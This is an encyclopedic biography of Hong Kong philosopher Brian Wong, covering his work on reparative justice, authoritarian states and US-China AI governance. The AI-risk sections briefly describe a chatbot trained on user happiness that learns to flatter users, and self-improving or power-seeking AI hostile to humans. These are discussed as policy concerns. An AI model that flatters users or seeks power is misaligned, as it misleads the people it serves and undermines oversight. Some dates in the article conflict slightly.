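# Brian Y. S. Wong: Hong Kong philosopher, founder of the Oxford Political Review and writer on China and AI

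## Education, the Oxford Political Review and the University of Hong Kong

Brian Wong Yue Shun is a political philosopher from Hong Kong and an assistant professor at the University of Hong Kong. Wong co-founded the Oxford Political Review, a magazine of politics and political theory. Wong works on the ethics of authoritarian rule and historical injustice, writes commentary on China for newspapers and magazines, and advises companies and investors on geopolitics. Several other public figures are also named Brian Wong.

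Wong has written about AI governance since about 2022, often with Boris Babic, a colleague in Hong Kong. This work covers existential risk and how the United States and China should handle AI. Their main disputed claim is that the two countries' competition over AI is not a race. AI governance is the set of laws, institutions and agreements that control how people develop and use AI. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. In this literature, AI alignment means making an AI system act on the goals and interests people actually want it to serve.

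Most public information about Wong's career comes from short biographies on the websites of universities, think tanks and conferences. Many of these share whole sentences, so Wong probably supplied the text. A 2015 newspaper report, the Rhodes Trust's register, the University of Hong Kong's staff page and Oxford's event listings confirm the main dates and posts. The biographies are the only source for Wong's exam rankings, types of client and several minor positions.

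### From Hong Kong to a doctorate

Wong traces the later work on colonialism and foreign policy to growing up in Hong Kong. In an interview with E-International Relations near the end of the doctorate, Wong said that the city's colonial past and a largely "Anglo-centric" international schooling led to an interest in colonialism and what might repair it. The interest in foreign policy came from watching tensions between China and the United States play out over the city. In a 2026 podcast for the Carnegie Council, an American institute for ethics in international affairs, Wong added a family reason, saying that a grandmother had lost both her parents and half of her uncles and aunts in the Japanese invasion of China. Wong also described trips to the mainland to compete in debates, and later to coach and judge them, as an early education in how fast the country was changing.

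The first independent record of Wong is a South China Morning Post story from September 2015, a year after the Occupy Central protests. *Bright minds for a bickering city* (Westcott, 2015) reported on four students whom a foundation set up by the property tycoon Walter Kwok was sending to Oxford, in the hope of training civic leaders for Hong Kong. Wong, aged 17 and formerly of Island School, was one of the two undergraduates. Wong told the paper that the aim was to improve political relations between Hong Kong and China, and that the city should think about how introducing democracy would affect those relations.

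Wong studied philosophy, politics and economics (PPE) at Pembroke College, Oxford, a three-year course that began in October 2015 and so ended in 2018, and graduated with a first. *Brian Wong*, the fullest recent biography, on the website of the French business school INSEAD, adds that Wong ranked ninth out of 240. It lists the degree as an MA, while the Rhodes Trust and the Oxford Political Review list a BA. The two are consistent because Oxford lets its BA graduates take the title of MA some years later without further study.

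Wong then completed an MPhil in political theory at Wolfson College with a distinction. Its dates can be inferred as 2018 to 2020, the normal length of the degree. Wong told the Carnegie Council of spending eight years at Oxford, and the Oxford Political Review's *Board of Directors* page gives 2023 as the end of the doctorate, which implies a start in 2015. The three-year PPE degree would have ended in 2018, and the doctorate began in 2020.

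Wong's doctorate was a DPhil in politics at Balliol College, Oxford, on a Rhodes Scholarship. Wong's thesis was about what citizens of authoritarian states owe for the wrongs of those states. The Rhodes Trust's *Brian Wong* page lists Wong under "Hong Kong & Balliol 2020". The scholarship pays for full-time postgraduate study at Oxford, and Hong Kong gets one scholar a year, according to *The Rhodes Scholarship 2020 for Hong Kong*, an application notice from the Chinese University of Hong Kong. The money comes from the estate of the imperialist Cecil Rhodes, an awkward source for someone who writes about what colonisers' heirs owe. Wong told the Carnegie Council about having argued in print, before taking up the scholarship, that the statue of Rhodes should go to a museum where people could learn the history around it.

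While studying for these degrees, Wong taught politics to undergraduates at Oxford and, on exchange, at Stanford. According to INSEAD's biography, Wong also coached debating at Eton College for four years and in 2020 became the first Hong Kong-born Chinese debater to reach the open semifinals of the world universities' championship.

### The Oxford Political Review

Wong co-founded the Oxford Political Review, according to the magazine's own list of directors, which names four founding members. The others are Michael Shao, then a PPE student at St Edmund Hall; Nicholas Leah, a postgraduate at Lincoln College who became managing editor and is now a barrister; and Chang Che, who took the same MPhil in political theory at New College and went on to cover Asian technology for the New York Times. E-International Relations also says Wong "co-founded" the magazine, but TIME's *Brian Wong*, an author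 page from Wong's doctoral years, says "the founder", possibly because Wong was the founding editor-in-chief.

The founding year is less certain, but the Review existed by 2019. According to its podcast notes, Wong, as editor-in-chief, interviewed the economist Daron Acemoglu that year. Wong held the post for three years and had left it by June 2023, when the magazine described a later editor, Simon Hunt, as a former editor-in-chief.

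The Oxford Political Review aims to "bridge the theory and practice gap", according to the Rhodes Trust's biography of Wong. It has published essays on current politics by students and young academics, and long interviews with political theorists and practitioners. Its *Brian Wong* page includes Wong's interviews with Noam Chomsky and Robert Keohane, a Princeton scholar of how states cooperate. Wong also interviewed two members of the Russian protest group Pussy Riot and the philosopher Peter Singer, who answered questions about effective altruism, the movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. Effective altruists have funded and written much of the research on existential risk, a field Wong later joined.

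Oxford students now run the magazine. Oxford Political Review's *Our Editors* lists Justin Daniels, a doctoral student in international relations at Somerville College, as editor-in-chief, with a staff drawn mostly from Oxford's master's and doctoral courses in politics. The magazine has published about three themed issues a year since late 2022, along with book reviews, interviews and articles on its website. The eighteenth issue, *Ghost in the Machine*, came out in March 2026 and was about what separates humans from machines. Around the same time, the website published articles on who is responsible for the actions of autonomous weapons and on legal liability for AI-written code that nobody properly reviewed. The nineteenth issue, on power and law, followed in June.

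Wong remains connected to the Oxford Political Review but does not edit it. Oxford's events calendar lists Wong among the hosts of a June 2023 panel on Turkey's elections, and OxTalks' *Brian Wong* shows that Wong returned as a speaker from Hong Kong for the launch of issue 15 at All Souls College in May 2025. Sources differ on Wong's formal role. INSEAD's biography lists Wong as chairman of the board, while the Review's own page lists Wong as "Founding Member & Director" and Shao as a former chairman. Both may be correct for different dates, so it is safer to say only that Wong sits on the board.

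### The Hong Kong appointment

Wong finished the doctorate in 2023 and joined the University of Hong Kong's philosophy department that year or the next. Integral Conversation's *Brian Wong*, a speaker's biography for a 2024 conference, lists Wong as an assistant professor. The University of Hong Kong's *People* page confirms the rank and gives the field as political and moral philosophy, particularly the responsibilities of citizens under non-democratic governments and how states and individuals respond to injustice.

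More recent biographies give the longer title "HKU-100 Assistant Professor". The prefix appears to come from a university recruitment scheme for academics. It does not mark a higher rank, and assistant professor is the lowest professorial rank, below associate professor.

The department helps explain Wong's turn to AI, since an unusual number of its members work on the subject. Babic, an associate professor with a law degree from Harvard and a doctorate in philosophy from Michigan, studies the ethics, law and policy of machine learning, especially in medicine. Herman Cappelen directs the university's AI&Humanity Lab. Simon Goldstein, Nate Sharadin and Frank Hong, who are also listed as staff, have each held posts at the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit focused on large-scale risks from AI. Wong, who arrived with a doctorate on authoritarian states and a sideline in Chinese foreign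 policy, found both co-authors and critics on AI in the department.

According to INSEAD's biography, Wong holds three further roles at the university. The first is a fellowship at the Centre on Contemporary China and the World, a research centre that was new in 2024. Wong's author page at *The Diplomat*, an Asian affairs magazine, also lists this fellowship. Wong also sits on the steering committee of the Hong Kong Ethics Lab and advises a programme on ethics, AI and society at the Institute of Data Science.

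Outside the university, Wong is an associate editor of *Inquiry*, a philosophy journal. Associate editors at such journals typically find referees for submitted papers and recommend whether to publish them. Wong also holds two policy-oriented posts at think tanks. One is as a "non-resident honorary fellow" at the Center for China Analysis of the Asia Society, a non-profit organisation based in New York. That title normally means an outside contributor with a job elsewhere. Wong is also a fellow and strategy adviser at the Oxford Global Society, an independent think tank in Oxford. The Diplomat's page also lists this post, but only the INSEAD text lists the Asia Society one.

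Some of the older positions listed in Wong's biographies have ended. Wong was a founding fellow and later a board member of Governance Partners Yangon, which was based in Myanmar and Hong Kong and trained people in policy work. Wong was also founding secretary of Citizen Action Design, a Hong Kong youth think tank, and co-founded Project Change, which supported young people in Hong Kong with mental health problems. In 2024 Wong was chief strategy officer of the HK-ASEAN Foundation, but the INSEAD biography no longer mentions it.

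### Columns and clients

Wong has written a column for the Hong Kong Economic Journal, a financial daily, since at least the doctoral years, and the latest biography still lists it. TIME's author page lists nine articles from October 2019 to September 2022, the earliest of them written during the MPhil. Five are about Hong Kong, on subjects including how its arrangement with Beijing could be reformed, what the 2019 district elections made possible, and how more than 220,000 people live in subdivided flats. Others cover gay rights in Asia and the protests against the coup in Myanmar. Only the last of the nine is mainly about the United States and China. The Diplomat published at least twelve more articles between January 2021 and April 2022, and these focus more on Chinese foreign policy. According to the biographies, Wong has also written for Foreign Policy, Aeon, the Financial Times and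 Nikkei.

Wong was advising large multinationals on "macro risks in Asia" before finishing the doctorate, according to a Rhodes Trust biography written at the time. Macro risks are political and economic shocks big enough to affect a whole market. INSEAD's current profile also lists hedge funds, investors and family offices (firms that manage the wealth of a single rich family) as clients, and says the work now covers the Global South. Wong told the Carnegie Council about also running courses for business executives and diplomats in Southeast Asia.

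The public profiles list the types of client Wong advises, without giving names or fees. This consulting work is relevant to Wong's commentary on China. Firms with money on both sides of the Pacific tend to want calm between the two governments, so a consultant who argues for calm is arguing for something such clients would like. That is no reason to think the arguments are wrong, and Wong was already talking about better relations between Hong Kong and the mainland at 17, before having any clients.

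## Who is responsible for injustice: the philosophical work and its use for AI

Wong's philosophical writing is about who has to repair an injustice when the obvious culprits are dead, out of reach or hard to identify. This question belongs to reparative justice, the part of ethics concerned with who owes what to repair a past or continuing wrong. Wong began with colonialism, moved on to authoritarian states and has recently applied the same ideas to AI.

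### Wrong without harm

In *On Relational Injustice*, Wong (2018) argued that colonialism could have been wrong even if, as defenders of the British Empire often claim, its colonies gained more than they lost. This student essay came second in the undergraduate category of the Oxford Uehiro Prize in Practical Ethics, and Wong (2019) published a version in the Journal of Practical Ethics.

The argument depends on distinguishing harm from wrong. On a common philosophical definition, an act harms people if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. Wong holds that an act wrongs people if they are justified in resenting it. The two usually go together, but Wong describes a case of wrong without harm on balance. A racist manager turns a homeless person away from a shelter on a freezing night, and the shelter later collapses and kills everyone inside. The refusal accidentally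 saved the person's life, but the manager still seems to have wronged them.

Wong calls this kind of wrong relational injustice. It occurs when a formal institution gives people an unjustifiably lower status because of prejudice against their group. Colonial governments answered to a foreign state or a settler elite, ranked their subjects below that elite, and in parts of Africa reserved many privileges for white residents. Wong argues that roads and money could not cancel this wrong, because people remained subjects even if they became richer. Many of the benefits were also by-products of projects meant to enrich the coloniser. Wong argues by analogy that a burglar who steals $1,000 does not repay the householder by happening to wake them and so saving them from an exploding microwave.

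One objection is that if colonial rule brought large enough gains, a rational person might have accepted a lower status in return, and it seems odd to say that an arrangement wrongs people who would be sensible to accept it. Wong concedes that this objection has some force. But the homeless person would also be sensible to prefer the racist refusal, since the alternative was death, and the refusal is still racist. Whether a bargain is rational depends on how a person's life goes overall, while relational injustice depends on how one party treats the other.

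The reply is convincing, but it shows only that colonised people had something to resent. A defender of empire could accept it and still say that the gains outweighed the wrong. The argument also depends on a claim about history, since Wong says only that colonial projects were unjust in this way to the extent that they imposed a lower status. Philosophers still disagree about whether colonialism is wrong in itself. Weltman (2026), in *What Is (Fundamentally or Per Se) Wrong with Colonialism*, describes one side as holding that colonialism has always been wrong in practice but that we can imagine a version without the wrong.

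### Moral debt

For an MPhil, Wong studied how anyone could repair a wrong like colonialism when most of the people who ran it or suffered under it are dead. Wong's book *Moral Debt* (2025) sets out a full answer.

Wong summarised the argument for the Carnegie Council in 2026. An injustice creates a debt that the perpetrator owes to the victim. If the perpetrator never settles it, the victim can pass the claim on, much as people leave their children a house or an unpaid loan. Many victims of slavery or massacre had no chance to pass anything on. In such cases, Wong argues, descendants can take up an ancestor's claim because they have their own interest in where they come from.

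The debt also passes to the perpetrator's heirs, though they are not guilty of the original wrong. If a thief gives a stolen book to a daughter, she should give it back, even though she did nothing wrong and may not have wanted it. Wong argues that refusing to pay a moral debt similarly taints a perpetrator's possessions, including intangible advantages, and so weakens the heirs' right to them.

A stolen book is easy to identify and return, but nobody can say what share of a modern British salary comes from the eighteenth-century sugar trade, and a slave trader's descendant who inherited nothing has nothing to hand back. The theory is easier to apply to groups, because states and companies can outlive their members. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Reparations for Historic Injustice* (2019) says that the government that enforced American slavery for centuries still exists and can arguably answer for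 it, even though the officials involved are dead.

Wong therefore calls the full theory Collective Moral Debt Reparative Justice. According to Rhodes House's *Scholars' Library*, it applies particularly well to groups organised enough to act as agents in their own right, and to people complicit in what those groups did. To decide who was complicit, Wong draws on the philosophers Christopher Kutz and Avia Pasternak. On their approach, people share responsibility for a group's act if they intended to play a part in it.

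Claims by descendants also face the non-identity problem. Suppose that in 1850 a colonial company seizes a farm from a man called Tan. Tan moves to a port to find work, meets a woman there and has children with her. In 2026 their descendant Mei asks the company for compensation. The company's lawyer replies that without the seizure Tan would have stayed on the farm and had a different family, so Mei would never have existed. The lawyer concludes that the seizure cannot have left Mei worse off, so the company owes Mei nothing for harm.

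On the moral debt view, Mei can accept everything the lawyer says about harm and still have a claim. The company wronged Tan, who existed before the seizure, and never paid Tan for the land. Mei has inherited Tan's claim. If Tan had married someone else, other descendants would hold the claim instead, and the company would owe just as much. Wong told E-International Relations in 2022 that the MPhil framework could get around or answer the non-identity problem, and this seems right for a case like Mei's.

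It is less clear that the answer works for nations. Many present-day states would not exist in their current form without colonialism, because colonial powers drew their borders. Such a state would have to show that it inherited its claim from the peoples who lived there before.

Moral debt is also meant to explain why claims do not lapse just because time has passed. *Supersession-Proof Reparations* (Lambrecht 2025) defends redress against the "supersession thesis", which holds that circumstances can change so much that present demands of justice override old claims. If Tan's farm is now a town whose residents have nowhere else to go, giving Mei the land would wrong them. The company could pay her instead, but that too becomes harder to defend if its present owners are poor and Mei is rich.

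Wong separates the case for reparative justice from the case for cash reparations and does not insist on large payments, because money can end up with unaccountable rulers. Wong told the Carnegie Council that the minimum duty is to remember past wrongs, talk about them and apologise.

### What citizens of authoritarian states owe

Wong's doctoral thesis, *Towards a new theory of reparative justice under authoritarian states* (2023), turned from the heirs of past perpetrators to people whose own authoritarian government commits wrongs. In the open-access book *Reparative Justice in Authoritarian States* (2025), Wong argues that some of these people owe the victims something. The book's cases range from the Soviet Union and Suharto's Indonesia to present-day Russia, Iran and Myanmar.

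In the second chapter, *Demystifying Authoritarianism*, Wong defines authoritarian states as ones that shut out many political groups, restrict core political liberties and leave other branches of government and the public with little recourse against the executive. The theory focuses on "minimally decent" authoritarian states, which have some popular support, do not control every source of information, and do not use extensive surveillance or violence against a large part of the population.

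The central idea is authorisation. People who authorise a lawyer to sign a contract for them must honour it, and Wong thinks citizens can have a similar relationship with a state. Thomas Hobbes argued that people authorise the state because it provides basic goods, such as security, that they would otherwise lack. Immanuel Kant traced authorisation to the state's ability to represent everyone's will by protecting their freedom and equality. In *The Case for Authorisation*, Wong draws on both traditions and concludes that citizens who authorise a state to act for them should bear at least some liability for the injustices it then commits.

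Nobody has to vote or sign anything for this to happen. According to Wong, in *The Comprehensive Authorisation Model*, citizens "objectively" authorise an unjust act by their state when four conditions hold:

- The government provides them with a wide enough range of benefits.
- It does not violate their core private freedoms.
- The act falls within a reasonable interpretation of the state's overall mandate.
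- Some procedure gives them a reasonable chance of influencing the decision.

How much they owe depends on how much they benefit and how much influence they have. Citizens can also authorise a state "subjectively". *Citizen Liabilities for State-perpetrated Injustices in Non-Democracies* (Wong, 2024) defines subjective authorisers as people who autonomously endorse the state as a credible interpreter and defender of their aims on the matter in question.

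Suppose a minimally decent authoritarian state invades its neighbour. An industrialist who lives well under the government and sits on a council it consults about the war may authorise the invasion objectively, whatever they privately think of it. A pensioner with no influence authorises it subjectively by sincerely believing that the government is fighting for people like them. A factory worker who opposes the war and has no say in it authorises it in neither way. The industrialist and the pensioner would owe the victims compensation, opposition to the injustice, and apology or commemoration. The factory worker would not owe these on the grounds of having authorised the invasion.

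Pasternak excuses more people than Wong does, arguing in *Responsible Citizens, Irresponsible States* that most citizens of non-democratic states do not fully participate in the state and should not have to make up for its wrongs. Wong also rejects blanket blame, and told E-International Relations that holding all Russians responsible for the invasion of Ukraine would be hasty. But Wong's 2024 article argues that theories based on participation leave out people who take no part in a wrong and still seem liable, such as the pensioner. This is in slight tension with *Moral Debt*, which uses participation to decide who was complicit in historical wrongs, because the two theories could imply different conclusions about the same bystander.

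A more basic objection is that people who cannot safely resist owe nothing. Jubb (2014) argues in *Participation in and responsibility for state injustices* that any test of citizens' responsibility must properly account for the state's power to coerce them. Wong's conditions already excuse many of these people, since those who lack private freedoms or any influence have not objectively authorised the state. For the rest, Wong requires in the opening chapter, *Introduction*, that the duties be feasible and not too burdensome. The industrialist might be unable to protest in the street but able to support victims' families or argue for a ceasefire inside the council.

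In *Praxis*, Wong adds a duty to push for reforms that make it easier and safer for other responsible people to act. So someone who cannot safely oppose an injustice today may still have to help make opposition safer. Wong favours gradual reforms, arguing that radical overhauls rarely turn out well.

These replies protect vulnerable citizens, but the more brutally a state treats its people, the fewer of them will have objectively authorised it, so the victims of the worst governments may have the fewest citizens to claim from. Huseby makes the related complaint that theories of democratic authorisation cover too few cases and need a backup that considers, among other things, who can best bear the cost.

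The condition about influence is also hard to meet. By Wong's definition, the public in an authoritarian state can do little to restrain the executive, so few people outside the elite are likely to have a reasonable chance of changing a decision. For ordinary citizens, the theory has to rely on subjective authorisation. This requires free endorsement, which is hard to establish where the government controls much of the news and people have reason to hide their opinions.

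### Who answers for harm caused by AI

Wong described two routes from this work to AI in *The Middle Powers' Stag Hunt*, a 2026 episode of Policy Prompt, a podcast from the Canadian think tank the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI). One route was through geopolitics, and the other was through colonialism and authoritarian rule. Low-paid workers in emerging economies label data for AI systems, and companies and governments collect people's personal information to build them. Wong thinks these practices raise the older questions about historical debts and unaccountable power.

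Wong and Babic discussed their book on AI and geopolitics on the podcast, where Wong explained why they find two standard theories of responsibility insufficient. The liability model holds that responsibility for a harm belongs to identifiable agents who caused it and can be blamed. It works well for an engineer who deliberately trains a chatbot to produce racist content, or for a commander who uses an untested language model to select targets despite knowing the dangers.

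It works less well when many people each contribute a little and none of them intends the result or fully understands the system. Investigators who insist on finding a culprit may then blame whoever was closest to the accident. Wong used the term "moral crumple zone" for this position, in which a person absorbs the blame as the front of a car absorbs a crash. Wong's examples include a frontline designer, a low-level bureaucrat who approves a language model, and a teacher who shares an AI subscription with a student.

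The social connection model comes from the political theorist Iris Marion Young, whom Wong has named as an influence since the doctoral years. On this view, everyone who takes part in an unjust structure shares a forward-looking duty to change it, without being blamed for it. This avoids scapegoating the bureaucrat, but Wong and Babic think that, taken to an extreme, it lets powerful people off too lightly. An executive who knowingly profits from a dangerous system could claim to be merely connected to the harm, like everyone else. Young, however, kept the liability model for identifiable wrongdoers and offered her own as an addition, so Wong and Babic's combined view is closer to hers than the contrast suggests.

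They propose using both models and reforming the structures around them. Suppose a junior official approves software that checks welfare claims for fraud, and it wrongly stops payments to 2,000 families. The supplier's tests had shown a high error rate, but an executive left the results out of the sales documents. A senior official had set a tight deadline and cut the staff who handled appeals. The junior official saw only a short summary and had no power to delay the purchase.

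Under a crude liability model, the junior official is the easiest person to blame because their signature is on the form. Under a pure social connection model, everyone involved should help to fix the system, but the executive escapes blame for hiding the results. Under the combined view, the executive would be to blame for hiding them, and so would the senior official if they knew or should have known the risks. The junior official would share the duty to put things right, by reporting errors and helping families appeal, but would not be to blame unless they had seen the test results and signed anyway.

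In the interview, Wong called for reforms that increase transparency, encourage people to take responsibility and align companies' profits with that responsibility. In the welfare case, these could mean publishing error rates before a purchase and withholding payment until after an independent test. Such rules would help the next families whether or not anyone could prove what the executive intended.

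Babic added that domestic law often comes too late or targets the wrong danger. Their example was OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that carries out tasks with permissions its user grants. It is open to inspection and its users consent to what it does, so it already addresses many of the concerns behind the EU AI Act, the European Union's main AI law. It can still cause serious, unexpected harm, including across borders. Babic and Wong therefore want international oversight, and Babic would add mediation and arbitration to settle disputes.

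The book on authoritarian states ties responsibility to benefit and influence, which suggests a rule for how much blame each person should carry, though Wong did not give one in the interview. In the welfare case, this would put most of the blame on the executive, who gained from the sale and could have stopped it, and very little on the junior official. Courts would still have to work out who knew what, which is difficult when a system's workings are obscure or a supplier keeps its records private.

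### Does democracy give people more control over AI?

Wong doubts that living in a democracy gives people much say over AI. Wong argued on Policy Prompt that citizens cannot vote for the companies that build AI, that lobbyists may influence or capture the regulators, and that avoiding corporate surveillance is often too burdensome to be a real choice. Wong said that people in a nominal democracy may feel no more able to influence how AI is used than people in a non-democratic state. On this view, a country's type of government matters less than the gap in power between its elite and everyone else.

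The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics* offers some support for the worry. It describes a "democratic deficit" in AI governance, arguing that people cannot take part if they do not understand the technology or know when officials are making decisions. It cites a study that ranked Canada 44th out of 47 countries for AI literacy.

But feeling powerless is different from having no power. Wong's own definition of authoritarian states points to what democracies add. In the welfare case, families in a working democracy could sue the government, a newspaper could publish the hidden test results, and an opposition party could campaign on the scandal. These actions don't guarantee a good outcome, and much of this happens after the damage, but the possibility gives officials and companies a reason to be careful that they would not have if the government controlled the courts and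 the press.

In the same interview, Wong gave an example of public influence, praising a European Union plan on AI and energy that drew on lobbying by small businesses, smaller member states and academics. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute also points to working models of participation, including city-level experiments and data cooperatives, but says mainstream policymaking tends to exclude them.

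Taken literally, the claim that people in democracies have no real say over AI also creates a problem for Wong's theory of authorisation. Under that theory, citizens objectively authorise an injustice only if they have a reasonable chance of influencing the decision. If they have no real say, few of them have objectively authorised what their governments do with AI, and those who do not actively endorse it would owe its victims nothing as authorisers. Wong wants citizens to build coalitions and press for better rules, and a weaker claim, that democracies give people less control over AI than they should, fits that aim better.

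## How writing on China and the United States led to AI risk

On CIGI's podcast in 2026, Wong described coming to AI by two routes, philosophy and geopolitics. On the geopolitical side, work on Chinese foreign policy had led Wong to think about how much freedom smaller states have between the great powers. Malaysia, for example, was building up its semiconductor industry, and other countries controlled supplies of rare earths. AI mattered to all of this, but Wong had not yet studied it.

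In a 2022 interview with E-International Relations, Wong reported having worked extensively on a framework for how China and the United States could manage existential risks, which supports the geopolitical half of this story. Wong listed this work under East Asian statecraft, separate from the philosophy of injustice, and called the two interests a "dyad". Wong said both reflected a hope of pushing Western scholarship beyond its usual boundaries. Wong did not connect colonialism or authoritarian rule to AI in the interview, and so probably made that connection later. Wong's interest in existential risk also predates the job in Hong Kong, though Wong credits colleagues there with strengthening the interest in AI.

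The interview also suggests an influence missing from the 2026 account. Wong was working on a "distinctly political" version of effective altruism and had enjoyed the philosopher William MacAskill's new book on what we owe to future people. Wong disagreed with MacAskill on how to weigh the best possible futures against the worst, and on the procreative asymmetry, the idea that a child's expected misery is a reason not to have the child, while expected happiness is no reason to have one. If the asymmetry holds, the happy lives that extinction would prevent count for much less, so the case for preventing extinction rests more on the people who would die.

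### Existential risk as a problem between states

In the autumn of 2022, Wong made the case for studying these risks in *Why Existential Risks Matter in International Relations*, an article in E-International Relations. Moral philosophers had written most of the work on existential risk, and Wong thought international relations specialists were neglecting it. Wars between states could cause a catastrophe. If Russia used a nuclear weapon in Ukraine and the war spread, smoke from burning cities could block out the sun for years. States would also have to cooperate to prevent catastrophes that none could prevent alone.

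Wong applied both points to AI. The United States and China were trying to outmanoeuvre each other over computer chips, and were talking less about AI and drones as trust declined. Wong feared that without agreed rules, an "AI race" between them would become a race to the bottom. Wong and Babic later rejected describing this competition as a race.

The harm Wong expected from the race was the destruction of digital and data infrastructure, which would be terrible but would not wipe out humanity. In the article, he traced the risk of extinction to a separate source, a self-improving AI whose preferences diverge from human interests, and did not say how rivalry makes such a system more likely. One plausible answer is that a company afraid of a foreign competitor spends less time checking its system for such preferences.

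Wong replied to readers who find all this speculative by arguing that even a low probability of such great harm deserves attention. This argument works against someone who thinks the risk is small, but not against someone who thinks the story makes no sense, and it does not show how much a government should spend. In 2026 Wong cited the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance that AI causes human extinction within three decades. Other experts give very different figures.

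### Hostile models and a joint committee

Most of Wong's later articles on AI, China and the United States appeared on China-US Focus, a commentary website in English and Chinese. AI is a small part of what Wong writes there. The site lists ten articles by Wong for January to June 2026, and only one is about AI. The others cover subjects such as Myanmar's elections, Vietnam's economy and the war in Iran.

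Wong (2023), in *If the U.S. and China Can't Work Together on AI Regulation*, complained that both governments were writing AI rules as if the harms would stop at their borders. Wong's most unusual worry was that each country's AI systems might become hostile to the other country. China keeps much of its data behind a firewall, and leading American AI companies shut out users in mainland China and Hong Kong. Models in the two countries therefore learn from different data, and Wong thought they could pick up different prejudices.

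Suppose a naval officer asks an AI model why a foreign ship has changed course near a disputed reef. If almost all the model's training data on that navy describes it as aggressive, the model may interpret a routine manoeuvre as preparation for an attack. The officer moves closer in response, and the foreign captain consults a model biased against the officer's navy, which interprets this move as an attack too.

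Wong did not give an example of a model doing this. Separate data may also matter less than Wong suggested. A model trained on the whole internet would still learn from plenty of hostile writing about both countries, and developers can train a model to give balanced answers whatever text it was first trained on. The worry is most serious for military and intelligence systems, which governments are least willing to discuss.

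As a remedy, Wong proposed a joint safety committee of politicians, officials, academics and company representatives that would meet often and hold its in-person sessions on neutral ground. The committee would share findings about how AI systems behave, agree on rules for them, and set limits on training data and methods so that neither country's models learned to be antagonistic towards the other.

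Wong also wanted to protect some joint research from the growing suspicion on both sides. "Technical research", such as the design of chips and advanced AI, could stay restricted. "Management research" on governance and regulation contains fewer secrets, so Wong argued that universities should have fairly lenient rules for funding it jointly. Wong urged the two governments to renew their 44-year-old agreement on science and technology, which they had extended for only six months.

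The committee does not fit this division well, because its members could not set limits on training methods without technical information about how companies in each country train their models. Safety research is also hard to classify. Two universities could compare laws on harm from chatbots without access to any model, but they would need access to study whether a model deceives its testers.

### Hong Kong as a meeting place

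In November 2023 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed to hold official talks on AI risks. In *Hong Kong Can Serve as a Critical Site for Sino-American AI Engagement*, Wong (2024) called for Track Two talks as well, which are held between academics, lawyers, business people and other non-officials.

Wong now ruled out several subjects. Agreement on chips was unrealistic because the United States was trying to hold back China's semiconductor industry, and algorithms for military strategy and the use of AI in spying were too sensitive. Three subjects remained. Neither government wanted AI to make battlefield decisions in place of human commanders, neither gained from models with built-in bias against the other country, and each could learn from how the other regulates its companies.

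This list is more realistic than the 2023 plan, but checking models for prejudice would cross the new boundary. If the models that matter most are military, the two sides cannot check them without discussing how their armed forces use them. They could still exchange promises about human control, which would reveal much less.

Wong proposed Hong Kong as the venue. It is part of China and close to the mainland's technology companies, but has its own more internationally oriented laws on data, media and business. Its universities were already hosting conferences on AI with foreign speakers. However, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Hong Kong, as it did on the mainland. Microsoft had arranged access for thousands of university staff and students, and Wong wanted the city to negotiate wider access. American companies would set up research offices there in exchange for access to the market of the Greater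 Bay Area, which includes Hong Kong and nearby mainland cities such as Shenzhen.

Hong Kong could not deliver this bargain alone, because Beijing decides which foreign AI services may operate on the mainland. Wong also did not explain how the city would reassure American officials and engineers worried about surveillance. Wong acknowledged concerns about whether the city could stay distinctive. In the 2022 interview, Wong had been more critical of the city's politics, calling on its government to include more "dissenting and oppositional voices".

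By 2026 Wong had widened the role he proposed for Hong Kong. In *Hong Kong’s Cutting Edge in the World of AI Power*, published that April, he wrote less about a buffer between two rivals and more about serving countries that belong to neither side. He suggested that the city could use its common-law legal system to become a centre for mediating and arbitrating AI disputes, host United Nations bodies on AI, and train students from developing countries. He admitted that Singapore was a strong competitor and already had a framework for governing AI agents. Access to American models had partly improved because Google had opened its Gemini chatbot to the city, but OpenAI had not done the same. In *Hong Kong is the hub for China’s AI IPOs*, published in May, Wong and Chan (2026) again argued that the city could be more than a place where Chinese AI companies sell shares.

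The April article followed a conference at Wong's university. According to HKU's *Hong Kong Global AI Governance Conference 2026* (2026), the conference drew more than 400 participants and 38 speakers. Wong moderated a discussion of Chinese and American technology policy with Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, Mark Wu of Harvard and the podcaster Kaiser Kuo. He also moderated a panel on global governance that included researchers from Tsinghua and Alibaba.

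That is good evidence that Hong Kong can bring together experts from both countries, but official talks have been held elsewhere. The leaders met in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen in 2026, and their negotiators first discussed AI in New York. Shenzhen borders Hong Kong, so Hong Kong's location was not the obstacle.

### Three proposals for preventing extinction

Wong (2026) wrote about China and the United States again in June, in *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?* Senator Bernie Sanders had recently held a panel in Washington where two Chinese academics and two US-based colleagues discussed runaway AI. Two weeks later, Donald Trump said that he and Xi had talked about possibly working together on guardrails.

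Wong began with the example of a chatbot that is rewarded whenever a device detects that its user is happy. The chatbot learns to flatter the user and to show only opinions the user already holds. It does what its designers trained it to do, but people can disagree about whether it is aligned because they differ on whether alignment should serve a person's wishes or their interests. Wong argued that people can agree that an AI that threatens human survival is unacceptable without settling this question.

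That argument is useful to two governments that will not agree on political values, because it gives them something to work on anyway. But the chatbot does not show that extinction is likely. Wong asserted that dangerous systems "can and will happen" if alignment fails, without explaining how a failure would become severe enough to cause extinction.

Wong then made three proposals:

- A joint Track 1.5 committee, which mixes officials with outside experts, would draw up and update shared indicators of existential risk. It would cover dangerous autonomy, power-seeking and hostility to humans, and give scientists a safe way to pool warning signs about particular models.
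- The two governments would track and stop dangerous AI agents built or spread by malicious non-state groups. Wong quoted Christina Knight and Scott Singer on the possibility that someone "in Dalian, Dallas, or Delhi" could attack power grids or hospitals. Wong added that rogue states might use such agents for extortion.
- Universities in both countries would work together more openly on existential risk and on how to explain it to the public.

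Much of this comes from 2023, when Wong proposed a mixed committee and research exchange and mentioned hostile non-state groups. The main change by 2026 was that the committee would look for models that might be hostile to humans in general, rather than try to stop models from becoming hostile to China or the United States. It would also measure danger instead of limiting how companies train their models, which makes its task more modest and easier to start.

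Wong wanted the pooled warnings to cover closed models especially, because outsiders know little about them. His proposal is compatible with the 2024 list of forbidden subjects, which named chips, military strategy and spying but not safety tests on commercial models. It is harder to reconcile with the 2023 advice to keep the design of advanced AI separate from shareable research.

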